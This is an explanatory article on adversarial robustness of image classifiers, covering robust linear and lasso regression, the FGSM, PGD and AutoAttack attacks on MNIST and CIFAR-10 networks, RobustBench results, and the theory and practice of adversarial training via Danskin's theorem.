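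For robust training, Zhang's rerun subtracted ε‖w‖₁ from each margin and trained on the result for twenty passes, without running an attack. The 45 mistakes are therefore an exact worst-case count for the ℓ∞ limit, whereas attacks on deep networks give only lower bounds. The only caveat is that the code lets pixels go below 0 or above 1, which no real image file allows. An adversary restricted to that range would push each pixel in the same direction as before, but sometimes less far, and might fool the classifier on fewer images.

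The robust classifier's worst perturbation looked more like a zero than the ordinary classifier's did, so an adversary has to draw something closer to the other digit to change the answer. Zhang took the rise from two to nine mistakes on clean images as evidence of a fundamental trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Seven extra mistakes are weak evidence for that, particularly because the two classifiers were trained with different step sizes and for different lengths of time.

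### Lasso and ridge regression

In linear regression, the model predicts a number and the loss is usually the squared error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the robust version of this problem with older ways of keeping weights small. The adversary can shift the prediction by ε‖w‖* in either direction and always shifts it away from the target. If r is the error on the clean input, the worst-case loss is

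(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

Under an ℓ∞ limit, ‖w‖* is the ℓ1 norm, and the middle term resembles the penalty in the lasso. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Under an ℓ2 limit, the result is close to ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² instead. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost identical weights. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the two solutions can be identical when there are fewer parameters than data points, if the inputs meet certain conditions and ε is suitable.

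Adversarial training has an advantage over the lasso when the noise level in the data is unknown, as it often is. A good λ for the lasso depends on that level. In the robust loss, the middle term contains |r|, so the penalty grows automatically with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues proved error bounds for a choice of ε that does not require knowing the noise level. The square-root lasso, which takes the square root of the average squared error before adding the penalty, has the same advantage.

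The two methods are closely related. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) analyses an adversary who can divide one budget among all the data points, as in Xu and colleagues' result. If the budget limits the sum of the squared perturbation sizes, the adversary maximises the loss by moving each point in proportion to its error. The average loss is then (√MSE + ε‖w‖*)², where MSE is the average squared error on clean data. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is exactly the loss that the square-root lasso minimises.

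With more parameters than data points, many different weights fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that for any ε up to a certain threshold, adversarial training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, so raising ε within that range doesn't change the solution. Once ε is large enough, the optimal weights are all zero. The norm also has to match the attack, because the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm can still be very vulnerable to ℓ∞ perturbations when there are many input features.

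### Convex, but not always fast

For any fixed perturbations, the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, or bowl-shaped, in w and b. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so every local minimum of the robust loss is a global minimum. The formula already accounts for the adversary's best perturbation, so training doesn't have to alternate between attacking the model and retraining it.

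That function is still hard to minimize, because |wᵢ| has a kink at zero, where robust training puts many of the weights. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) note that training on FGSM perturbations, which are the exact worst case here, converges slowly. After k steps, the upper bound on the gap between the current loss and the minimum shrinks only like 1/√k. They move the norm from the loss into a constraint on an extra variable, which makes the loss smooth and improves the bound to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum.

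They were thinking more of genetics than of security. Their regression solver finished in under five minutes on the genomes of 504 wheat lines, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. With a default ε, the model explained 35% of the variation in the trait it predicted, compared with 38% for a lasso whose penalty was tuned by cross-validation.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies plain gradient descent on the ℓ∞ robust logistic loss, assuming that some linear classifier gets every training point right even under attack. The weights then grow without limit, but for any constant step size their direction converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. In one example, the points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) both have label +1, and ε = 0.25. With b fixed at zero, ordinary training ends up giving the first coordinate twice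 the weight of the second. Robust training ends up ignoring the second coordinate, because the adversary can reduce it to zero at the first point.

The direction settles very slowly, and the loss can fall slowly too. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps make the loss jump around at first but speed up training overall. Feng and Paudice proved that this speedup can fail to occur in the robust problem. For any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on ε. On such a dataset, the loss also keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. Convexity rules out bad local minima, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum within a given time.

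### From linear models to networks

When a linear classifier has ten classes instead of two, its highest cross-entropy loss under attack no longer has a simple formula. The loss depends on all ten scores at once, and as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class. The adversary can still calculate, for each wrong class, the perturbation that most favours that class over the correct one. Checking all nine wrong classes this way shows exactly whether an image is safe.

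"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear models, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The MIT lecture notes by Madry and colleagues add that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores are linear functions of the pixels as long as a perturbation does not switch any ReLU on or off. A larger perturbation can move the image into a region where the network has different slopes, and a formula based on the slopes at the original image may no longer give the worst case. FGSM still uses that formula, with the gradient in place of the weights.

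Convexity is also lost, with or without an adversary. The linear results extend more easily to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed features of the input. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) makes this extension.

One advantage of networks over linear classifiers is that they can keep the score constant around each training image while giving different images different scores. A linear classifier with nonzero weights cannot do this, because a given change in the input changes its score by the same amount everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a network with a single hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units, though training is not guaranteed to find it.

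## Gradient attacks on deep networks

In a deep network, changing one pixel can switch a ReLU on or off, which alters the effect of changing another pixel. The adversary therefore cannot treat each pixel separately, as it can with a linear classifier, and the inner maximum has no formula.

According to *Moving to neural networks*, a Korean summary of the third chapter of the notes, Kolter and Madry start the chapter with a network that has one input, one output and three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. They train it briefly on random numbers and compare its curve with a straight line. The network's curve is irregular. A small change in the input can raise the loss steeply, and the highest point within a given range is hard to find.

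A made-up classifier with one pixel shows what can go wrong. Suppose the adversary may change the pixel by at most 0.2, and the margin after a change of δ is

0.5 + δ − 12 · max(δ − 0.1, 0)

At δ = 0 the margin grows with δ, so an adversary who follows the slope darkens the pixel. This attack fails, because the margin is still 0.3 at δ = −0.2. Brightening the pixel to δ = 0.2 would have succeeded, because the ReLU is on there and the margin is −0.5. With one pixel, the adversary can check the whole range. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 10²³⁶ ways to set every pixel to one of its two limits, and the worst perturbation may not be among them.

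The adversary can still try perturbations. The loss at any δ in Δ is a lower bound on the inner maximum, however the adversary found δ.

### One step along the signs

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the network's loss with a linear approximation around the original image:

ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(hθ(x), y) + gᵀδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at δ = 0, and it contains one slope per pixel. Maximising the right-hand side is the problem that the linear chapter already solved. Each pixel should move by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

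δ = ε · sign(g)

If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by ε‖g‖₁. The attack needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The notes also derive the same formula by taking a step αg from δ = 0 and clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. If α is large enough, every pixel with a nonzero gradient reaches −ε or ε, depending only on the gradient's sign. Gu (2022) illustrates this for two pixels in *Adversarial Attacks*, a set of course slides based on the tutorial. In this case Δ is a square, and every gradient that points into the upper right quadrant leads to the upper right corner.

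FGSM is crude, but it often succeeds. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that it gave a network on MNIST an error rate of 89.4% at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87% at ε = 0.1. FGSM fails on the one-pixel classifier, though, because the slope at the original image does not reflect the ReLU that switches on at 0.1.

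### Why plain gradient steps barely move

The attack on the pig photograph was an example of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

δ := P(δ + α · ∇δ ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y))

The projection P moves δ to the nearest point of Δ. For an ℓ∞ limit, this again means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss.

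Zhang tested this version from the notes against a convolutional network for MNIST, with 1,000 steps and a step size α of 10,000. It was still not much more effective than FGSM, and it seemed to have no effect on one picture of a zero.

A step size of 10,000 looks absurd for pixels that run from 0 to 1, but the gradient is tiny when the network is confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

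(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where z_i is the raw score for class i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9999, the first coefficient is −0.0001 and the others add up to 0.0001. Suppose that a pixel has a slope of 1 on the difference between the scores of the second-placed class and the correct one, and that the second-placed class has all the remaining probability. The slope of the loss is then only 0.0001. With α = 0.01, the pixel moves by one millionth per step and would at first need about 100,000 steps to travel 0.1, whereas α = 10,000 takes it there at once. But if the network leaves only a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the wrong classes, even α = 10,000 moves the pixel by just a millionth. That probably explains the untouched zero.

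AI Village's *The Moat for AI* measured the same effect on colour images with 3,072 values each. The gradients had ℓ2 lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, while two random points in that space are typically between 18 and 40 apart. Its remedy was to give every step the same length, as the notes also do.

### Steepest descent

Instead of multiplying the gradient by a constant, the notes fix the size of the step and look for the best step of that size. Among all v with ‖v‖ ≤ α, steepest descent picks the one that raises the linear approximation gᵀv the most. Under the ℓ∞ norm this is FGSM's problem with α in place of ε, so the answer is α · sign(g). The update becomes

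δ := clip(δ + α · sign(∇δ ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

A signed gradient step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly α, however confident the network is. The step size α is in the same units as ε, and FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* uses 20 steps of 0.01 for an ε of 0.1. Ten steps are enough to reach the limit, which leaves ten for pixels whose slope changes sign along the way. Gu's rule of thumb is to make the step size α a small fraction of ε and the number of steps a small multiple of ε/α. Madry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 when they tested their networks at various values of ε. These steps add up to 2.5ε, so a pixel can cross its whole range of 2ε with 0.5ε of movement left.

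The same method works for other norms. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step of length α is α · g/‖g‖₂, as in the linear case. If δ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

For a targeted attack, the adversary takes the same steps on the objective that made the network classify the pig as an airliner. Gu warns that such an attack can fool the network without reaching its target, since a third class may end up with the highest score. One alternative in Gu's slides is to raise the target class's score while lowering all the others.

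PGD can still get stuck. On the one-pixel classifier, it starts at 0, walks to −0.2 and stays there. If it starts at a random point between −0.2 and 0.2 instead, it has a one in four chance of landing above 0.1, where the slope leads to the successful perturbation at 0.2. Ten random starts would find it with a probability of 94%. The full attack on one image, including restarts, looks like this:

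```
repeat R times:
    δ = random values between −ε and ε, one per pixel
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if the network's prediction for x + δ is not y:
        return δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

The two lines that clip x + δ keep the pixels between 0 and 1. They are not in the notebooks.

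### The attacks on MNIST

The notes compare the attacks on three networks trained on all ten digits. One has a single hidden layer of 200 units, another has three hidden layers, and the third has four convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units. In Zhang's rerun, their error rates on clean images were 2.85%, 2.10% and 1.05%. Zhang then attacked all three with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and called the loss of accuracy very obvious.

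In the fourth chapter, Kolter and Madry report that after ten passes through the training data, their convolutional network misclassified 1.06% of clean test images and 70.8% of the same images under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1. After the first pass, the error rates were 3.1% and 66.7%, so further training lowered the clean error but raised the error under attack.

*Introduction To Adversarial Examples* (Haim, 2021), a set of lecture slides from the Weizmann Institute that credits the tutorial, compares FGSM and PGD on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The network's error was 1.3% on clean images, 59.3% under FGSM and 92.7% under PGD. Someone who had tested it only with FGSM would have concluded that it withstood attack on about 41% of the images, when the true share was at most about 7%. The PGD error is well above the one in the fourth chapter of the notes, so Haim's network or settings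 probably differed from those used there.

### Pixels darker than black

As in the linear experiment, the code for attacking networks keeps δ within its limits but lets x + δ go below 0 or above 1.

Most attack code keeps pixel values in the valid range. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats clipping to that range as part of FGSM. In a demonstration that aims to make a classifier label an image "guacamole", Anish Athalye clips the image twice in each step, first to keep it close to the original and then to keep its pixel values between 0 and 1. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also required valid pixels in *mnist challenge*, a public contest to attack one of their networks.

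The omission makes Δ too large. The background of an MNIST digit has the value 0, so at ε = 0.1 a background pixel should stay between 0 and 0.1. In the notebooks it can range from −0.1 to 0.1, which is twice as wide. Some successful perturbations may work only because they use impossible pixel values. The 70.8% is a correct lower bound on the robust error for the set of perturbations in the code, but not necessarily for real images.

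Clipping only the finished adversarial image is not enough, because the clipped version may no longer fool the network. The attack has to enforce the pixel limits during the search, so that it focuses on pixels that can still change. The pig attack's code doesn't enforce them either, but this probably matters less there, since few pixels in a photograph are within 2/255 of pure black or white, while most MNIST pixels are at or near a limit.

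### A hundred thousand restarts

Random restarts help only if some of them reach a higher loss. Madry and colleagues tested this in 2017 by running PGD from many random points around the same image, on both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained to resist PGD. In runs from 20 starting points, the loss rose steadily, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values. They then picked five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 points around each one. The final losses for a given image and network were close together, with no outliers.

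The runs ended at different perturbations, which were about as far apart as random points in Δ and lay in nearly orthogonal directions. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface apparently has many separate peaks of similar height.

Madry and colleagues concluded that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use only gradients of the loss. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher local maxima of the loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only adversaries with realistic computing time. They also conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

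That concession is important because restarts can easily miss a narrow peak. Suppose PGD reaches a certain peak only if ten particular pixels each start in the correct quarter of their range. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 restarts would have only about a 9% chance of finding the peak. All the restarts also used the same loss and update rule, so every run shares any weakness in either.

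Similar losses do not make restarts pointless, either. An image close to the decision boundary can change its label after a small rise in the loss. The results of the MNIST contest, in which ε was 0.3, show how much this can add up to:

| Attack | Date of entry | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
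| First-order attack on score differences | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Running the attack with fifty restarts fooled the network on 290 more of the 10,000 test images than a single run did. Over almost the next four years, other researchers' attacks lowered accuracy by only another 1.62 percentage points, so the conjecture has held up very well for this network and this norm.

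PGD did much worse when the norm changed. Madry and colleagues attacked the same kind of MNIST network under an ℓ2 limit, and PGD could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, without gradients, showed that the network was far more fragile than the PGD results suggested. The network's first layer had learned to turn pixels nearly pure black or white. A small change to a pixel therefore often has no effect on the output, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking.

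### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that works on any defence without tuning. They attributed most of standard PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

With their replacement, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε to explore Δ and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far.

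Taking the sign of the cross-entropy gradient helps when the gradient is small, but not when the computer has rounded it to exactly zero. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first. If the network's last layer multiplies all its scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the second class now has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD cannot move. A defence can produce such scores unintentionally. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD effective again.

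Cross-entropy can also prefer the wrong perturbation. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the loss is 0.92 and the prediction is right. If the correct class has 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner avoids this by taking the highest wrong score minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network errs. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide by another difference. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

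−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 8 and 5 it is −0.4, and it remains −0.4 if the network multiplies all of them by 100.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with a targeted form of DLR loss that tries nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

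Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks that do not randomise. In all but one case, the accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The choice of loss often made the difference. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 networks by Madry, Atzmon, Pang and their respective colleagues, and by Wang and Zhang, at an ε of about 8/255:

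| Network | Accuracy in original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a universal adversary. Both versions of Auto-PGD use only gradients, yet one leaves nearly 90% of the images correctly classified and the other leaves none. The conjecture survives if read narrowly, because it was about how high the peaks of a given loss are, and DLR is a different loss. Madry and colleagues drew the practical conclusion that a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. This is false for networks in general, but it was roughly right for the networks they had studied,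 which were trained on PGD. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of those networks by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point on MNIST.

Improving the step size mattered less than improving the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the best standard version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% across the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. Switching standard PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 50.5%. For a better test from the notebook's PGD function, changing the loss should therefore come before adding more steps.

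Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST. Its random search beat PGD with 50 restarts on Madry and colleagues' own network, although they had expected adversaries without access to gradients to be weaker. This does not refute the conjecture, which covered only gradient methods, but real adversaries can use other methods.

### Testing a defence today

PGD is still the first attack newcomers learn. The current documentation of SecML-Torch, an open-source library for testing models, builds on it much as the notes do. In *Restarts and Ensembles*, the user runs PGD from several random starts and keeps the strongest result for each image. In other lessons in *Evasion Attacks*, the user changes the loss when gradients are zero and averages repeated gradients when a defence adds random noise.

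Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and it has become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% on both measures. The runner-up, MeanSparse, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

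MeanSparse adds an extra operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. The adapted attack used Auto-PGD but replaced that operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The same substitution also lowered the accuracy of another MeanSparse network, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The network at the top of that list has no such operation, and the best known attack lowered its accuracy by 0.01 points more than AutoAttack did, or one image in 10,000.

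Designers can overfit their defences to a fixed set of attacks, even unintentionally. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit attacks adapted to particular defences, especially when AutoAttack's checks flag a result as possibly too optimistic.

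## Adversarial training

Training a robust network by gradient descent requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ, but PGD can only approximate that loss. The method in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* is still short, attacking each training image and then taking an ordinary training step on the attacked version.

### The training loop

```
repeat for each batch B of training examples:
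    G = 0
    for each (x, y) in B:
        δ = perturbation the attack finds for (x, y) with the current θ
        G = G + gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to θ, δ held fixed
    θ = θ − (α / |B|) · G
```

The attack in the notebook is PGD with 20 steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the update takes one more of each, so training requires about 21 times the usual computation. The attack's backward passes also leave unwanted gradients on the parameters, which the code clears just before it computes the update.

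Kolter and Madry mention two common refinements. One is to train on some clean images as well, which tends to lower the clean error slightly. The other is to start PGD from a random point in Δ. If every attack starts at δ = 0, the network can learn a loss that is shallow at that point but steep nearby, so PGD has little gradient to follow. The notebook's PGD function has an option for random starts, but the training run leaves it off. Madry and colleagues used random starts in 2017, but only one per image in each pass over the training data, because the image would get a new start in the next pass.

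### Danskin's theorem

The loop holds δ fixed when it computes the gradient, although a change in θ would also change the best attack. The justification is a theorem by Danskin from 1966. Write f(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in Δ. The theorem has three conditions:

- Δ is compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded. Norm balls are.
- f is differentiable in θ for every δ.
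- The gradient ∇θ f(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Then φ has a slope in every direction h, namely

φ′(θ; h) = max hᵀ∇θ f(θ, δ*), over all δ* that maximise f(θ, δ)

If there is only one maximiser δ*, this simplifies to ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ f(θ, δ*). The trainer can then find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant and differentiate as usual.

A one-pixel linear classifier shows why the trainer can treat the worst perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient. Let the pixel be x = 0.5 with label +1, the weight w = 2, the constant b = 0 and ε = 0.2. The worst perturbation is −0.2 for any positive w, so the margin under attack is 0.3w and its slope in w is 0.3, the same as for an ordinary training pixel with the value 0.3. Small changes in w leave the worst perturbation at −0.2, so treating it as fixed gives the correct slope. When the worst perturbation lies inside Δ, it can move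 as the weights change, but small movements of δ near a peak barely change the loss.

Kolter and Madry caution that the theorem applies only if the attack finds the exact maximum, and that formal claims are very hard to make otherwise. Madry and colleagues add that ReLU networks violate the differentiability condition, but dismiss this problem because the kinks occupy no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. For attacks that find only a local maximum, they suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set around that point, where it is the global maximum. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but a higher peak elsewhere in Δ can rise at the same time.

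### How good does the attack have to be?

Kolter and Madry's practical claim is that training works better the better the attack solves the inner problem. The CIFAR-10 results of Madry and colleagues support it. They trained the same wide network in three ways, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, and measured its accuracy:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
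| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to recognise these patterns instead of becoming robust to them. This is called label leaking. Training reduced the average loss on FGSM examples, but PGD could still fool the network on every test image.

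Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, qualified the claim. They measured how much an attack had left undone at a perturbation δ with

ε‖g‖₁ − δᵀg

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at x + δ. The first term is the most that a linear approximation could gain within the limit, and the second is what δ already gains. Suppose ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05). The measure is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is the gain from moving the second pixel to −0.1. It is zero at a local maximum, so it cannot reveal a higher peak elsewhere.

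On CIFAR-10, networks whose attacks scored close to zero late in training ended up more robust. Early in training, strong attacks were unnecessary and could do harm. Wang and colleagues got a significantly more robust network by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes. They also found that raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40 made little difference once there were enough steps to reach the limit. Attack quality therefore matters mainly towards the end of training, and extra steps do not reliably improve it.

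### The result on MNIST

For their own demonstration, Kolter and Madry trained a fresh copy of their convolutional network on PGD examples with ε = 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.01. They made ten passes through the training data and reduced the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after the fifth. The errors on the 10,000 test images fell quickly:

| After pass | Clean error | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.89% | 17.02% |
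| 2 | 2.05% | 6.23% |
| 5 | 1.07% | 3.41% |
| 10 | 0.85% | 2.83% |

After the same number of passes, the ordinary network had a clean error of 1.06% and an error of 70.8% under the same attack. Adversarial training removed about 96% of the errors under attack.

Learning was slow at first. In its first pass through the training images, the network misclassified an average of 71.5% of the attacked images, whereas the ordinary network misclassified 27.2% of the clean ones. Madry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn at all and give every image the same label, even when ordinary training would have made them accurate.

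The robust network also made fewer mistakes on clean images, 85 instead of 106. Kolter and Madry call this an artifact of MNIST and tell readers not to expect it elsewhere.

### Testing against other attacks

A network can be good at resisting the attack it was trained on and bad at resisting others, as the FGSM-trained network was. Kolter and Madry therefore attacked the robust network in several more ways:

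| Attack | Steps | Step size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.1 | 2.58% |
| PGD, as in training | 20 | 0.01 | 2.83% |
| PGD, longer | 40 | 0.01 | 2.86% |
| PGD, "small_alpha" | 40 | 0.05 | 2.84% |
| PGD, random start | 40 | 0.01 | 2.84% |

Kolter and Madry describe the fourth attack as more fine-grained, with a smaller step size, but the code sets α to 0.05, five times the default of 0.01. With ε = 0.1 and a start at zero, each pixel's perturbation can take only five values, from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.05, compared with 21 at the default step size. The attack is therefore coarser than the one used in training. A step size of 0.005 would have matched the description, and 40 such steps would still have covered twice the distance from zero to the limit. The label in the printed output also differs from the one in the code, so the displayed code may not be exactly what produced the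 number.

The mistake probably matters little for this network, because the results of all the PGD runs are within three images of each other. However, the five attacks are not fully independent. They all use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so a network that hides this gradient could pass every test. The combined error of the attacks is at least 2.86% and could be somewhat higher, since the network may have misclassified slightly different images in each PGD run. Kolter and Madry recommend trying other optimisers and several random restarts before trusting the model, though they don't do so in this chapter.

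### Plotting the loss

Kolter and Madry then ask why adversarial training works when other defences have failed, and look for an answer in the shape of the loss. They take the first test image and plot the loss as a surface over two directions. One direction, s, contains the signs of the gradient at the original image, and the other, r, is a random pattern of signs. Each point of the plot shows the loss for

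δ = a·r + b·s

with a and b between −0.1 and 0.1. For the ordinary network, the loss climbs steeply along s and, after some movement along s, varies rapidly along r too. The robust network's plot looks bumpy only because its vertical axis covers a much smaller range. On the ordinary network's scale it would be completely flat. Kolter and Madry conclude that such models appear to be "genuinely robust" and do not merely hide the direction in which the loss rises.

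The plot illustrates what a robust loss should look like, but it can't support that conclusion by itself. It covers one image and a two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional space. Moving in a random direction rarely harms even a vulnerable network, so most of the information comes from the direction s. Kolter and Madry acknowledge that a steep direction might exist outside the slice.

A network that does hide its gradient could produce the same plot. If its scores are large enough for the gradient to round to zero, every entry of s will be zero, and the plot will show only the effect of random noise. It will look flat even if a better attack could easily fool the network.

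The plot also extends beyond the perturbation set. Where the signs in r and s agree, a pixel changes by a + b, which reaches 0.2 at a corner of the plot. Only points with |a| + |b| ≤ 0.1 are allowed perturbations, and they make up half of the plotted square. This makes the robust network's flatness more impressive, but some of the ordinary network's steep rise may lie outside the allowed set.

Years of failed attacks are much better evidence. The network in the public MNIST contest was trained in roughly the same way, with a larger limit of 0.3. After the first PGD runs with restarts, outside attackers reduced its accuracy only a little further.

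### Several worst cases at once

Madry and colleagues drew a corollary from Danskin's theorem that also covers cases with more than one maximiser. They wrote that if δ* is any maximiser and the gradient ∇θ f(θ, δ*) is not zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

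Madry and colleagues took the gradient as the direction h and correctly derived from the theorem that φ rises along h. They then wrongly concluded that φ falls along −h. That follows for a smooth function, but φ can have a kink where two perturbations both maximise the loss, and at a kink it can rise in both directions. For example, the absolute value |θ| is the maximum of θδ over all δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser, and |θ| rises in both directions. In *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture from the Swiss university EPFL, Cevher (2023) uses this example to explain the error.

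Since |θ| is already at its minimum there, no step could have lowered it. With two parameters, a trainer can go wrong even though a good step exists. Suppose an image has two worst perturbations, and the loss under them is g₁·θ and g₂·θ, up to a constant, with

g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

At θ = (0, 0) the two losses are equal. The table shows what happens to them after a step of any size t > 0:

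| Step | Change in g₁·θ | Change in g₂·θ | Change in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −t·g₁ | −5t | +t | +t |
| −t·g₂ | +t | −2t | +t |
| t·(0, −1) | −t | −t | −t |

Training on either perturbation alone makes the network worse against the other and raises the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate doesn't help. A step that combines both gradients works, since one third of g₁ plus two thirds of g₂ is (0, 1). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applies the idea to language models, likewise attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example.

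Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It collects several adversarial examples for an image and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and training was more stable. Cevher's slides for *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* show that this comparison used a setting covered by the theory. A separate test added three features the theory leaves out: ReLUs, momentum (which averages recent updates) and batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network). Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training still performs better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

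### Does the missing guarantee matter?

Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties can cause the same problem because training takes steps of a finite size. When one perturbation is even slightly worse than all others, Danskin's theorem gives the right gradient, but only a small enough step is sure to lower the maximum. In the example, if the loss under the second perturbation starts 0.01 below the loss under the first, a step along −g₁ lowers the maximum only if t is less than 0.01. Near-ties are probably common, because Madry and colleagues found many separate peaks of similar height around each image. Cevher uses similar measurements to argue that the worst perturbation is typically not unique.

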